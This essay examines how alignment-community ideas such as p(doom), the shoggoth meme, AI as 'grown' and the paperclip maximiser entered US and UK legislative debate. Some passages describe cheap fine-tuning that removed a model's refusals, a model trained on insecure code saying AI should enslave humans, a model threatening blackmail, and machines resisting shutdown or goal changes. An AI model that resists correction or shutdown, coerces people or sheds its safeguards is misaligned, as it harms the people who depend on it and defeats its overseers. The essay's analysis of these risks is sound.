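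Afterwards Schumer told reporters that some people were less worried about catastrophe than he had expected. Todd Young, one of the two Republican hosts, seems to have wanted a better question than the one he had just heard. In the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, he says that it would be easy to sort risks into doomsday and not doomsday, but that there are "many gradations in between", and that the Senate needed both a vocabulary and a method for measuring them. A p(doom) can't express degrees of severity, because it gives only the likelihood of an outcome that either happens or does not.

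Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, listed four points on which he thought everyone could agree, including federal support for alignment research, but none of them involves a probability. Written statements from 15 of the 17 guests are also public and are listed in the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. The exchange about p(doom) is known only from journalists and the people who spoke to them. Schumer, the most powerful member of the Senate, had used the alignment community's term in a Senate building, but his published remarks did not put it in the official record.

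### Congress in September 2026

For most of the next three years, p(doom) remained a specialist term. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate: "I personally think it is >10 per cent within the next decade."

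Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Many people took Hubinger's reply for a blunder or for marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. The figure was not unusual, as Hinton had said 10 to 20 per cent and Elon Musk up to 20. But it was new to most of the people who read it, and Hubinger's job was to prevent the outcome.

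Members of Congress responded within days. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) put the number promoting AI proposals in the dozens, from both parties. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, describes most of what they wanted:

- Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI.
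- Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran that would make developers build in a "kill switch" that a person could use.
- Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee, an idea Lieu had also put to Democratic leaders in private.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said that they would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

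Sanders also invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September, with Hinton, Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra as speakers (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). On a daytime talk show, Senator Ted Cruz, whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks".

Others were unmoved or wary. Moran, despite his bill with Lieu, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudence. An anonymous senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring lawmakers such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. President Trump said he had no such concerns and, according to the Associated Press, called the fears a "hoax" four days later. House Republican leaders had four working days left before the election and planned to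 spend some of that time on a data centre bill. Several Democrats described AI as a task for 2027 if they won a majority.

None of the members quoted by Solender and BNN Bloomberg gave a probability or said they accepted Hubinger's. They reacted to insiders' fear. The proposals would presumably have been the same if the figure had been 5 or 20 per cent.

### Which event, by when and on what condition

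Two people can state the same p(doom) and mean very different things. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, asks people who worry about AI to give up the term, partly for this reason. King notes that it may mean the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, soon after someone builds AGI, or soon after someone builds superintelligence. *Taboo P(doom)*, a LessWrong post, objects that the term also combines extinction with disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer control their future. Preventing one may take different measures from preventing the other.

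Published estimates support this. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Eliezer Yudkowsky co-wrote, quotes estimates from nine researchers. The table lists some of these alongside figures from Hubinger, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and MIRI's leadership.

| Who | Figure | Event | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
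| Hubinger (2026) | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | None stated |
| Paul Christiano (2023) | 20% | Most humans die | Within 10 years of powerful AI | Someone builds AI that makes human labour obsolete |
| Christiano (2023) | 46% | Humanity has irreversibly spoiled its future | Within 10 years of powerful AI | As above |
| Victoria Krakovna (2023) | About 20% | Krakovna's own death from AI | Before 2100 | None stated |
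| Amodei (2025) | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | None stated |
| MIRI's research leadership | Over 90% | Human extinction | No date | Governments make no aggressive response soon |

Christiano gave two figures in the same year, one more than twice the other, and a reporter could have printed either as his p(doom).

A person's p(doom) can also change a great deal depending on whether it assumes that AGI will be built. The chance of doom from AGI by a given date is the chance that somebody builds AGI by then, multiplied by the chance of doom if they do. Someone who puts each of these at a half has a p(doom) of 25 per cent, as does someone who is certain that AGI will arrive but puts the chance of doom afterwards at a quarter. These two people would probably disagree about much of what a legislature should do. Bengio has explained his own figure of about 20 per cent in this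 way, giving even odds that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade, and rather better than even odds that the AI, or people using it, would then turn it against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying those gives more than 25 per cent, so he must have allowed for something else, perhaps the chance that such an attack would fail.

The date matters just as much. If the yearly risk *r* is constant, the chance of getting through *n* years safely is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a total risk of 10 per cent, this equals 0.9, so *r* = 1 − 0.9^(1/n). Ten per cent within ten years is about 1.05 per cent a year, and ten per cent within 100 years is about 0.105 per cent a year. At 1.05 per cent a year, the total risk over a century would be 65 per cent.

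About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent. If Hubinger is right and the risk is spread evenly over the decade, an average person is more likely to die because of AI than from everything else combined. If the risk were 10 per cent over a century, it would be about a seventh of the risk from everything else. Nobody expects the risk to be spread so evenly, because it depends on when somebody builds a sufficiently capable system. The calculation only shows how much information is lost when someone quotes "10 per cent" without a time period.

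Readers also can't easily tell what evidence a figure is based on. Hinton has said that he would put the risk above 50 per cent on his own judgement, but lowers it to between 10 and 20 per cent to account for other experts' views. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his figure was over 80 per cent, up from about 20 per cent two years earlier. He may have had good reasons for such a large change, but readers can't learn them from the figures alone.

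### Two figures in the House of Lords

By January 2026 peers in the British Parliament were also quoting such numbers, though they did not use the term p(doom). Lord Strasburger told the Lords on 29 January that a majority of AI researchers in a 2022 survey had given at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. *If Anyone Builds It* reports the share as 48 per cent of 738 respondents, slightly short of the majority he claimed. An opponent could have correctly replied that most of the researchers put the chance below 10 per cent.

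He may have confused two surveys. His phrase about outcomes "as bad as human extinction" matches the summary of a larger survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. Or he may have meant another question from the 2022 survey. AI Impacts, which ran that survey, asked some of the researchers how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, and their median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent, so at least half of them gave 10 per cent or more.

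But loss of control is only one way AI could cause a disaster, so a disaster of that kind cannot be more likely than an AI disaster of any kind. Different people answered the two questions, and chance may explain part of the gap. Even so, the wording seems to have shifted the answers by about the difference between a majority and a minority. Only about one in six of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and worried researchers may have been more or less likely to reply than others. In the 2023 survey, the median for the next 100 years was 5 per cent, while the mean was 14.4 per cent because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. Spread evenly over a century, 5 per cent is about a twentieth of the yearly risk that Hubinger's estimate implies.

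Lord Fairfax of Cameron told the Lords on 8 January that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at 10 to 25 per cent, according to Hansard. Axios attributes the 25 per cent figure to Amodei, but for things going "really, really badly". The range probably comes from a 2023 podcast interview, in which Amodei gave 10 to 25 per cent as the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. He included people misusing AI, AI provoking conflict between states, and societies failing to cope. Some of those disasters would leave most people alive, so Lord Fairfax applied the range to a worse event than Amodei had described.

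Nobody in either debate corrected these figures. On 29 January Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, said that serious and knowledgeable people "talk about risks of 10% or so", without specifying the event or a date. Speakers can easily repeat a percentage, but they usually omit the definition that gave it meaning.

A few weeks earlier, on 17 December, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had tried a different scale. The transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), records Sir Desmond Swayne saying that he had been sent Yudkowsky's book unsolicited and had never heard of the author. He then asked two American professors to rate their concern about superintelligence from one to 10. "Eleven," said Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at Louisville. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school said four or five, and asked the committee not to let his answer discourage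 it from listening to people who would say eleven. Yampolskiy later noted that their average was around eight.

One advantage of an answer like eleven out of ten over a p(doom) is that nobody could mistake it for a measurement. But a score for concern combines how likely someone thinks a disaster is with how much they would mind it. Mollick might have thought extinction very unlikely and still answered five.

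### Disclosure or false precision

People who defend p(doom) say that it makes vague fears explicit. A witness who tells a committee that AI poses "serious risks" could mean a one in a million chance or a one in two chance, and the committee would not know which. Schumer's question was crude, but within a few minutes the answers showed that some of his guests thought the danger negligible and others thought it comparable to Russian roulette. Russell could notice that the zeros came from people with money at stake only because Schumer had asked everyone the same question. Hubinger's figure had a similar effect in 2026. The 2023 extinction statement had called for the risk to be a global priority without saying how large its signatories thought it was, and many people seem to have assumed that the risk was remote.

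One drawback of p(doom) is that stating a number suggests somebody has measured or calculated something. In 2011, Shane Legg of DeepMind was asked for the chance that badly made AI would cause human extinction within about a year of reaching human level. He answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and added that he did not think anybody had a good estimate. Jan Leike of Anthropic has accepted a range of 10 to 90 per cent. These are honest answers, but a headline writer will be tempted to quote only one end of the range. King adds that using the term has become a way to signal membership of a group, which puts off people outside it.

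Forecasters can normally show that their probabilities are reliable by making many predictions and counting how often they come true. Nobody can do this for extinction, so the best available check is their record on related questions, which is not encouraging. Mollick told the committee that in 2022 some of the world's best forecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Industry insiders gave it 8 per cent. Systems from two companies did it in 2025. One surprise does not prove that a forecaster is bad, since events with a 2.3 per cent chance sometimes happen, but it gives no reason to think that experts who put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent are overestimating the risk.

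Russell raises a different objection, which is more important for a legislature. Unlike the probability of rain, the probability of an AI disaster depends on what governments and companies do. A reader of King's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that people treat p(doom) like a constant of physics, which encourages fatalism. Yudkowsky's side agrees. The page from If Anyone Builds It calls a single figure defeatist, because a high number may reflect a belief that the world cannot prevent disaster or a belief that it could but won't. It also criticizes people in Silicon Valley for trading their numbers like baseball cards.

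Both sides have a point, and they are mostly talking about different uses of the number. Asking for it works well as an opening question, because a lawmaker can find out who disagrees with whom and then ask why. But as the Lords debates show, the number is a poor finding for people to quote later.

### The comparison with aircraft

To explain Hubinger's estimate to ordinary readers, Axios imagined Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing did not know how to make it safe. Lord Strasburger had made a similar comparison in January, when he said that even a 1 per cent risk would be "unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry".

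He is far more clearly right about aviation than about nuclear power. Regulators expect an airliner's maker to show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft has about a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per hour of flight. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, so a 1 per cent risk per flight would mean about a thousand crashes daily. For nuclear power, American regulators have long used a benchmark of one in 10,000 a year for an accident that damages a reactor's core, which adds up to about 0.6 per cent over 60 years of operation. Such an accident need not be fatal, and the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 is not known to have killed anyone. Whether a 1 per cent risk is unthinkable therefore depends on the event and the period, as it does for AI.

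Engineers also base the aviation figures on tests of parts, models they can check and records of many millions of flights. Hubinger's 10 per cent is one expert's judgement about machines that do not exist yet, so it would be wrong to divide one number by the other and claim that AI is millions of times more dangerous than flying.

The comparison still holds in one respect, which is that a regulator would require an aircraft's maker to produce evidence of safety and would not accept a guess from its head of safety. A guess of 10 per cent from inside the company would show that it had no such evidence. On this reading, the weakness of p(doom) as a measurement counts against the developers. The AI case is also worse because people who distrust an aircraft can choose not to fly, and because aviation became safe by learning from crashes, which is not possible with extinction.

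Opponents of strict rules can reply that grounding one model of aircraft does the public little harm, because other aircraft will still fly. Halting advanced AI might delay new medicines, and might leave a less careful company or country to build the next system. The comparison with Boeing leaves out these possible effects of not building.

### Policies that the number favoured

A single figure for every kind of catastrophe lends support to remedies that would cover them all, such as a pause, a moratorium or a ban, whereas separate figures would support narrower measures. Ng dismissed accidental extinction but thought that terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon deserved more study. He suggested that companies that make biological organisms should screen their customers more strictly, and that developers should keep hard-to-find dangerous knowledge out of training data if models turned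 out to reveal it. A kill switch of the kind Lieu wants might help if operators lost control of a system, but it would not stop a terrorist whose AI works as intended.

Many who use the term think the exact value doesn't matter once it is above roughly zero. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that 5 per cent would be more than enough to justify shutting down the entire field of AI. With eight billion people alive, a 5 per cent chance of extinction equals 400 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. By this reasoning, business as usual is acceptable only if the answer is zero, which may be another reason several of Schumer's guests gave that answer.

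But people with similar estimates of the risk can support different policies. Lord Strasburger cited a risk of 5 to 20 per cent and called a moratorium "our only hope". In the same debate, Lord Markham accepted a risk of about 10 per cent but opposed a moratorium that only some countries would observe, because he feared that the others would build superintelligence first. They disagreed about how much a moratorium would reduce the risk, which p(doom) does not measure.

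MIRI's estimate is more useful to a legislator in this respect because MIRI specifies what it assumes governments will not do. A senator could learn how much protection each guest expected from a bill by asking for two estimates, one if Congress passed the bill and one if it did not.

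## The shoggoth, God-like AI and the claim that AI is grown

Since late 2022, the alignment community's best-known picture of a language model has been a cartoon of a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, wearing a small smiling mask. The cartoon spread among people who build and study AI, and within months it reached national newspapers. Legislators seem not to have used it. They have instead said that developers "grow" AI systems, or compared AI to more familiar monsters.

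### Two monsters and a mask

On 30 December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Twitter user wrote that humans couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, so they had modified it to be understandable. Another user, @TetraspaceWest, replied with a crude black-and-white drawing of two identical creatures with tentacles and many eyes. One is labelled "GPT-3", and the other, labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF", has a smiley-face mask on one of its tentacles. The joke is that RLHF, the training step that made ChatGPT polite, changed only what people see.

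In Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness* (1936), an extraterrestrial race makes shoggoths as slaves. The shoggoths can grow whatever organs a job requires, and they eventually rebel. They have no language of their own and speak by imitating their masters' voices, a trait that suits language models better than the tentacles do.

People disagree about what the drawing means. O'Toole (2024), in *Meme in AI*, a post to an American Dialect Society mailing list, quotes @TetraspaceWest telling the New York Times that the shoggoth stands for something that thinks in a way "totally different from the way that humans think". On this reading, it need not be evil or sentient, but its true nature might be unknowable. O'Toole goes further, interpreting the creature as indifferent to human needs and the mask as its way of pretending to care. According to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*,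 the image means that companies hide the true powers of AI tools to sell them. The most popular comment under that entry complains that chatbots are too restricted to be enjoyable, and the next warns in earnest that humanity is not on track to survive.

### The three-part version

On 5 February 2023, a user called @anthrupad posted a more elaborate drawing of the monster, with arrows linking three of its parts to the three stages of training.

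The largest part, a body with a gaping mouth, stands for pretraining. Developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. GPT-3 has 175 billion of these numbers, and nobody chose any of them by hand. The resulting model can continue a recipe, a sermon or a threatening letter, and it may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

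A pinkish human face growing out of the body stands for supervised fine-tuning. In this stage, developers continue training the model on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers written by people, and it starts to behave like an assistant.

A yellow smiley ball stands for RLHF. In this step the developer adjusts the model towards answers with high predicted ratings, but OpenAI's method also penalises it for changing too much. Roughly, it maximises

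*r* − β log(*p*new / *p*old),

where *r* is the predicted rating of an answer, *p*old is the probability that the fine-tuned model gave to that answer, *p*new is the probability it has now, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The method therefore preserves much of the earlier model on purpose. By OpenAI's figures for the version of GPT-3 that it trained this way, fine-tuning and RLHF together took less than 2 per cent as much computing power as pretraining. A small mask on a large body was a fair picture of the proportions.

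The shoggoth metaphor is less accurate now. In July 2025, the developer xAI said it had used about as much computing power on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pretraining. This newer kind of training mainly rewards correct solutions and finished tasks, so it does much more than make a model polite.

### Goujon and Ricci's study

The most detailed history of the meme is *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, by Goujon and Ricci, two researchers in Paris. They searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts that combined "shoggoth" with terms such as "AI" or "RLHF". They collected 2,520 posts and kept 1,271 after cleaning, along with 630 images, dating from February 2014 to January 2024. They grouped the images by visual similarity and read forum threads, newspaper articles and technical papers to work out how people had used them.

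They trace the comparison to June 2015, when somebody leaked an image from Google's DeepDream project to Reddit. DeepDream exaggerates whatever patterns an image-recognition network detects, and it could turn a photograph of clouds into a mass of eyes and dog-like faces. One of nearly 190 commenters asked whether it had created a shoggoth. For the next seven years, people mostly made the comparison because computer-generated pictures looked like Lovecraft's monsters, but the 2022 drawing applied it to the model itself.

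Goujon and Ricci find that the meme has served both to mark membership and to teach. To enjoy the first drawing, a viewer had to know what RLHF was and recognise Lovecraft, and it helped to notice that the silhouette came from a fan site for the webcomic *Homestuck*. Enthusiasts put the shoggoth on stickers and mugs and made soft toys of it. The three-part version is much better for teaching than the first drawing. The two functions helped each other, because outsiders who kept seeing the strange image asked what it meant, and insiders enjoyed explaining it.

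The study shows convincingly how the image spread on one platform among people who typed its name, but it does not test whether they understood language models better afterwards. According to Know Your Meme, Elon Musk's version got 72,000 likes before he deleted it. It showed a greenish monster and a chatbot's stock phrase about being helpful, with nothing about the stages of training.

### From X to a government taskforce

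Helen Toner brought the image closer to government in early March 2023, when she used the three-part monster in a Twitter thread to explain how developers train a language model. She sat on OpenAI's board and worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which advises American policymakers. The thread had nearly 700,000 views by the time Goujon and Ricci wrote about it. The New York Times published its article on the meme on 30 May 2023, the same day the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement.

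In Britain the main link is Ian Hogarth, the investor whose essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" appeared in the Financial Times in mid-April 2023. Goujon and Ricci list it among the articles that brought the shoggoth into wider debate. Hogarth proposed that anyone trying to build God-like AI be required to work in a sealed, highly secure facility, which he called the Island, and to release nothing until it was provably safe. On 18 June, the government announced that he would chair its new AI taskforce. The taskforce later became the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 frontier models by January 2026, according to the minister Lord Leong in Hansard.

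Hogarth, who had helped to publicise the shoggoth, went on to run a public body that examines AI models. He had also invested in dozens of AI companies and had co-written a well-known annual report on the field since 2018, which are more obvious reasons for a government to appoint him than the cartoon.

Nobody used the word "shoggoth" in the Lords debate of 8 January 2026, and a general web search for it together with "Hansard", "Lords" and "Commons" found no use in Parliament. This is weak evidence, because the search did not cover Hansard's own search engine, the Congressional Record or the written evidence that committees publish. The word may well be rare in these records, since a member who used it would have to explain both Lovecraft and RLHF before making a point.

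### "Grown" in the House of Lords

The idea behind the three-part monster did reach Parliament. In the January debate, Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, said that modern AI systems are "not built in a piece-by-piece fashion, like a machine, but grown". She concluded that nobody, including their creators, understands them, and called this "frightening indeed".

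Baroness Foster's only indication of a source was the phrase "I understand". The image of AI as something grown probably comes from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the insides of neural networks. In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic credited Olah with saying that such systems "are grown more than they are built", and compared training to growing a plant or a colony of bacteria. Within weeks, ControlAI was recommending a shorter version to its staff. That September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Grown, Not Crafted". During the debate, Lord Fairfax and Baroness Ritchie both thanked ControlAI for its help, so a ControlAI briefing is the most likely source for Baroness Foster too, but she did not mention one.

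The idea that people might build a machine without understanding its workings is much older than the metaphor. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested building a machine that could learn like a child, and remarked that its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. At the July 2023 Senate hearing, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023), senators heard that even the creators of AI systems might not understand them. Senator Bernie Sanders made a similar point without a metaphor in August 2026, when he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about a technology that "nobody can fully understand, predict or control". In the letter, reported in Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026), he also reminded the companies that they had promised to stop if their systems became too risky to control.

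Calling AI "grown" tends to blur the differences between Sanders's three verbs. Sailors used tables to predict tides long before anyone could explain why tides occur, and riders control horses without knowing much about how their brains work. Baroness Foster also infers too quickly that something "grown" is not understood. Biologists know a great deal about living things that nobody designed, and Anthropic's researchers have started to do similar work on language models. In 2024 they found a pattern of activity inside one model that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model began to generate claims that it was the bridge. Such findings still explain only a small part of what a model does, so "poorly understood" would be accurate.

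Describing AI as "grown" corrects the mistaken assumption, encouraged by the word "bug", that a programmer wrote a rule for each behaviour and can look it up. But it can also suggest that developers have little control over the result, even though they choose the data, the size of the model, what the training rewards, which tests the model must pass and when to release it. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who spoke just before Baroness Foster, said that AI becomes "unsafe by design" when companies develop it for profit and without accountability. If it escapes control, she said, that will be "because we have designed systems in which no one is responsible".

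Baroness Foster was describing the model and Baroness Kidron the company and the market around it, so both peers could be right. English law can already hold people liable for harm done by things they keep but did not design and cannot fully control. Under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it does even if the keeper was not careless. A government that accepted the metaphor that AI is grown could apply the same principle to AI developers.

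### Frankenstein in Washington

American politicians used an older monster metaphor in September 2026, after the Anthropic researchers' warnings. A TechRadar story by Hale (2026) about lawmakers who wanted guardrails before the midterm elections had the headline "Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping". The headline does not name the speaker, who was presumably one of those lawmakers. A few days later, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona warned that AI could become a "monster on the loose" and accused President Trump of dismissing the need for guardrails, according to *Gallego Warns AI Could Become ‘Monster on the Loose’* (2026), a partisan account on Blog for Arizona that favours Gallego.

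Frankenstein is a more useful reference than the shoggoth because far more people have heard of him, and politicians cite films for the same reason. Lord Fairfax recommended *Ex Machina* to his fellow peers. At a House hearing in 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip that he said came from *The Matrix* and showed a rogue AI army. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi objects that the clip was not from that film, but concedes that this sort of thinking can lead lawmakers towards important truths. Film references also make those truths easier to dismiss, and Lord Leong assured the Lords that MI5's warning about AI was not about "panic or science fiction scenarios".

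The Frankenstein line fits the events of that month because it makes the creator the one who raises the alarm, but it fits the technology less well. In Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, Victor Frankenstein assembles his creature from body parts, which is the piece-by-piece construction that Baroness Foster said does not happen with AI. Victor also runs away from the creature as soon as it comes to life, rather than the creature escaping from him, and it turns violent only after he and everyone else have rejected it. A legislator who took the novel seriously might worry less about containing AI and more about companies that release a product and then neglect it.

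A European Parliament resolution of February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics begins by mentioning Frankenstein's monster, alongside Pygmalion and the golem of Prague. The image appeared earlier in disputes about biology. In 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked whether Harvard's planned experiments with recombinant DNA were the answer to Dr Frankenstein's dream. The city council suspended the riskier experiments for some months while a board of local residents studied them, then allowed them under extra safety rules. Vellucci's image may have helped bring about the pause, but the final rules depended on what the board learned.

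### Omaar's objection to "God-like"

In a written statement for the December 2023 Senate forum, Omaar traced most doomsday fears to Hogarth's phrase "God-like AI". Hogarth wrote that "a three-letter acronym doesn't capture the enormity" of AGI, and defined "God-like AI" as a superintelligent computer that learns by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. Omaar's statement, which criticizes the phrase, is on a Senate website and contains one of the clearest uses of "God-like AI" in the official record.

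Omaar argued that religious metaphors for science convey a story rather than facts. In Omaar's view, people who accuse scientists of "playing God" are suggesting that scientists are arrogant and fallible, and that disaster will follow unless someone steps in. They are seldom expressing a religious belief, and they play down the benefits of the research. Omaar's comparison with the Large Hadron Collider was part of this argument. People feared the collider would create a black hole, and it was nicknamed the "God machine". Physicists there found what newspapers call the "God particle".

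This conflates two claims. Hogarth's phrase describes how powerful a machine might be, while people who say its makers are "playing God" are accusing them of presumption. Someone could think it proper to build a superintelligence and still expect it to be immensely powerful.

The collider example also fails to show that religious language causes panic. "God particle", a name for the Higgs boson, comes from the title of a 1993 book by the physicist Leon Lederman, who wanted people to support particle physics. The Higgs boson has nothing to do with black holes. Omaar's examples show that the black-hole fear drew on scientific papers, including one from 2001 which argued that such colliders might become "black hole factories". When the fear spread, CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, had physicists review the evidence and published their safety assessment in 2008, before switching the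 machine on. A legislator could reasonably conclude that AI developers should do the same, and Omaar accepted that potential risks should not be ignored just because a catastrophe did not happen.

Omaar is more convincing about what the word "God-like" adds. It suggests a being that can do anything, which a government could hardly regulate. A real system might be far better than people at programming and persuasion and still need electricity, chips and permission to use a bank account. Hogarth chose the phrase to argue for slowing down, but it could just as easily encourage fatalism or persuade an ambitious government to try to build such a system first.

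### One hidden creature or many characters

The drawing depicts politeness as a late addition, and there is good experimental evidence for this. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model then behind ChatGPT, on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. It then complied with many harmful requests it had previously refused.

The idea that the mask hid a single creature with wishes of its own has much less support. The meme spread alongside a theory that contradicts that idea. In the 2022 essay "Simulators", a LessWrong writer known as Janus argued that a pretrained model is less like an agent than a simulator that can produce many different characters. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander popularised this view in January 2023, and Goujon and Ricci report that @TetraspaceWest's drawing got its colours on that occasion. On this view, a threatening character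 is no better evidence of the model's true self than a kind one.

An experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) helps distinguish between these possibilities. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions about a fifth of the time, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the researchers used the same code but changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model may have inferred what sort of character would secretly sabotage someone's program, and then played that character. The results fit this explanation better than they fit a mask slipping from a fixed monster.

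The philosophers Cappelen and Dever make a more cautious argument about alien minds in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024). They point out that a system that prints "Lucie is high risk" may not mean that Lucie is high risk. It might be using English words to express categories that no human language has, or it might mean nothing at all. They think that the AI systems familiar to them have nothing like desires. They also think that people could learn to communicate with a system whose concepts were alien, for instance by finding human concepts that play a similar role. Their argument shares the meme's best point, that fluent English is weak evidence of a human-like mind, but does not imply that the system is monstrous or unknowable.

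AI systems could still acquire goals. A system that developers reward for finishing long tasks may well learn to pursue goals persistently, and that worry is stronger now than it was for GPT-3. But such goals would come from that training, whereas the drawing suggests that they existed before developers added the mask.

Others have used the shoggoth to comment on institutions. In January 2023 a Twitter user replaced the monster with Leviathan, the giant made of citizens who represents the state in Thomas Hobbes's book. That June, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argued in the Economist that markets and bureaucracies are shoggoths people have lived with for centuries, since they are also vast, impersonal and hard for any individual to understand. Legislators might have found this version more useful, because they have long experience of making such institutions answer to the public.

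### Testing, research and bans

If a model's good manners are a thin layer, testing it through polite conversation is nearly worthless. The mask metaphor therefore supports having outside testers try to get past the model's refusals and examine versions from before and after safety training. The growing metaphor also supports testing, because a grown system has no blueprint for inspectors to check. Similarly, American regulators can approve a medicine without knowing how it works if trials show that it is safe and effective.

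Testing of this kind was among the main proposals in Congress in September 2026. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Hawley said that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it". Senator Maria Cantwell also called for independent testing. Monster metaphors probably had little to do with these proposals, because Blumenthal had been asking for tests and audits since 2023.

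Tests cannot show what people should want from AI. Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, told the Lords that the AI Security Institute examines what models do, but not what they should do. She suggested an inquiry like Mary Warnock's into human embryo research, which began in 1982 and produced a 14-day limit on experiments that has lasted 40 years. The shoggoth metaphor leaves out the question of what AI should do, because it depicts AI as a monster that people would obviously not want.

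Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, has little point if a model is as unknowable as the shoggoth, but is the obvious thing to do if a model is more like an unfamiliar plant. Amodei used the plant comparison in 2025 to argue for this research. He wanted researchers to be able to detect most of a model's problems reliably by 2027, and hoped they would get there before models became overwhelmingly powerful. ControlAI teaches its staff nearly the same comparison as part of the case for prohibiting superintelligence. Both start from the fact that developers do not understand what they have grown, but they disagree about whether anyone will understand it in time.

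## The paperclip maximiser and the machine that resists being switched off

Being able to switch off an AI system is an obvious precaution when nobody can be sure what it will do. The alignment community's most famous thought experiment, about a machine that makes paperclips, illustrates why that precaution might fail. Official records rarely mention the paperclips, but the argument behind them has spread further, through talk of a plug that nobody can pull, a model that threatened blackmail, and a Californian "kill switch" bill.

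### Paperclips since 2003

In March 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky told the Extropians mailing list that he worried about an AI that had only computational intelligence and was devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. He added that this sounds stupid only because people judge it by their own morality. The same year Nick Bostrom published the best-known version in a paper on the ethics of advanced AI. In it, a well-meaning team makes a mistake in a superintelligence's goal system, and making paperclips becomes the machine's top goal. It turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom wrote that a machine with such a goal would resist "with all its might" any attempt to alter that goal.

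Nobody in the story is malicious, including the machine. Its goal is also so trivial that readers can't reassure themselves that a sufficiently clever machine would choose something worthwhile. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered the obvious fix of asking for a fixed number of paperclips, such as a million. The machine could never be certain that it had counted correctly, so it might go on acquiring resources to check.

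Yudkowsky has since complained that people misread the story as being about a careless order, in which somebody types "make paperclips" and the machine obeys too literally. He says he meant a machine whose development leaves it with a goal nobody asked for, such as making tiny molecular shapes that happen to look like paperclips. Some LessWrong writers now call it a "squiggle maximiser" for this reason. Wording orders better would help with a careless order but not with Yudkowsky's machine, which resembles the game-playing agent that learned to run to the right when its trainers wanted it to fetch a coin. But in Bostrom's version the cause is a design mistake, so the popular interpretation is understandable.

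### Why almost any goal favours staying on

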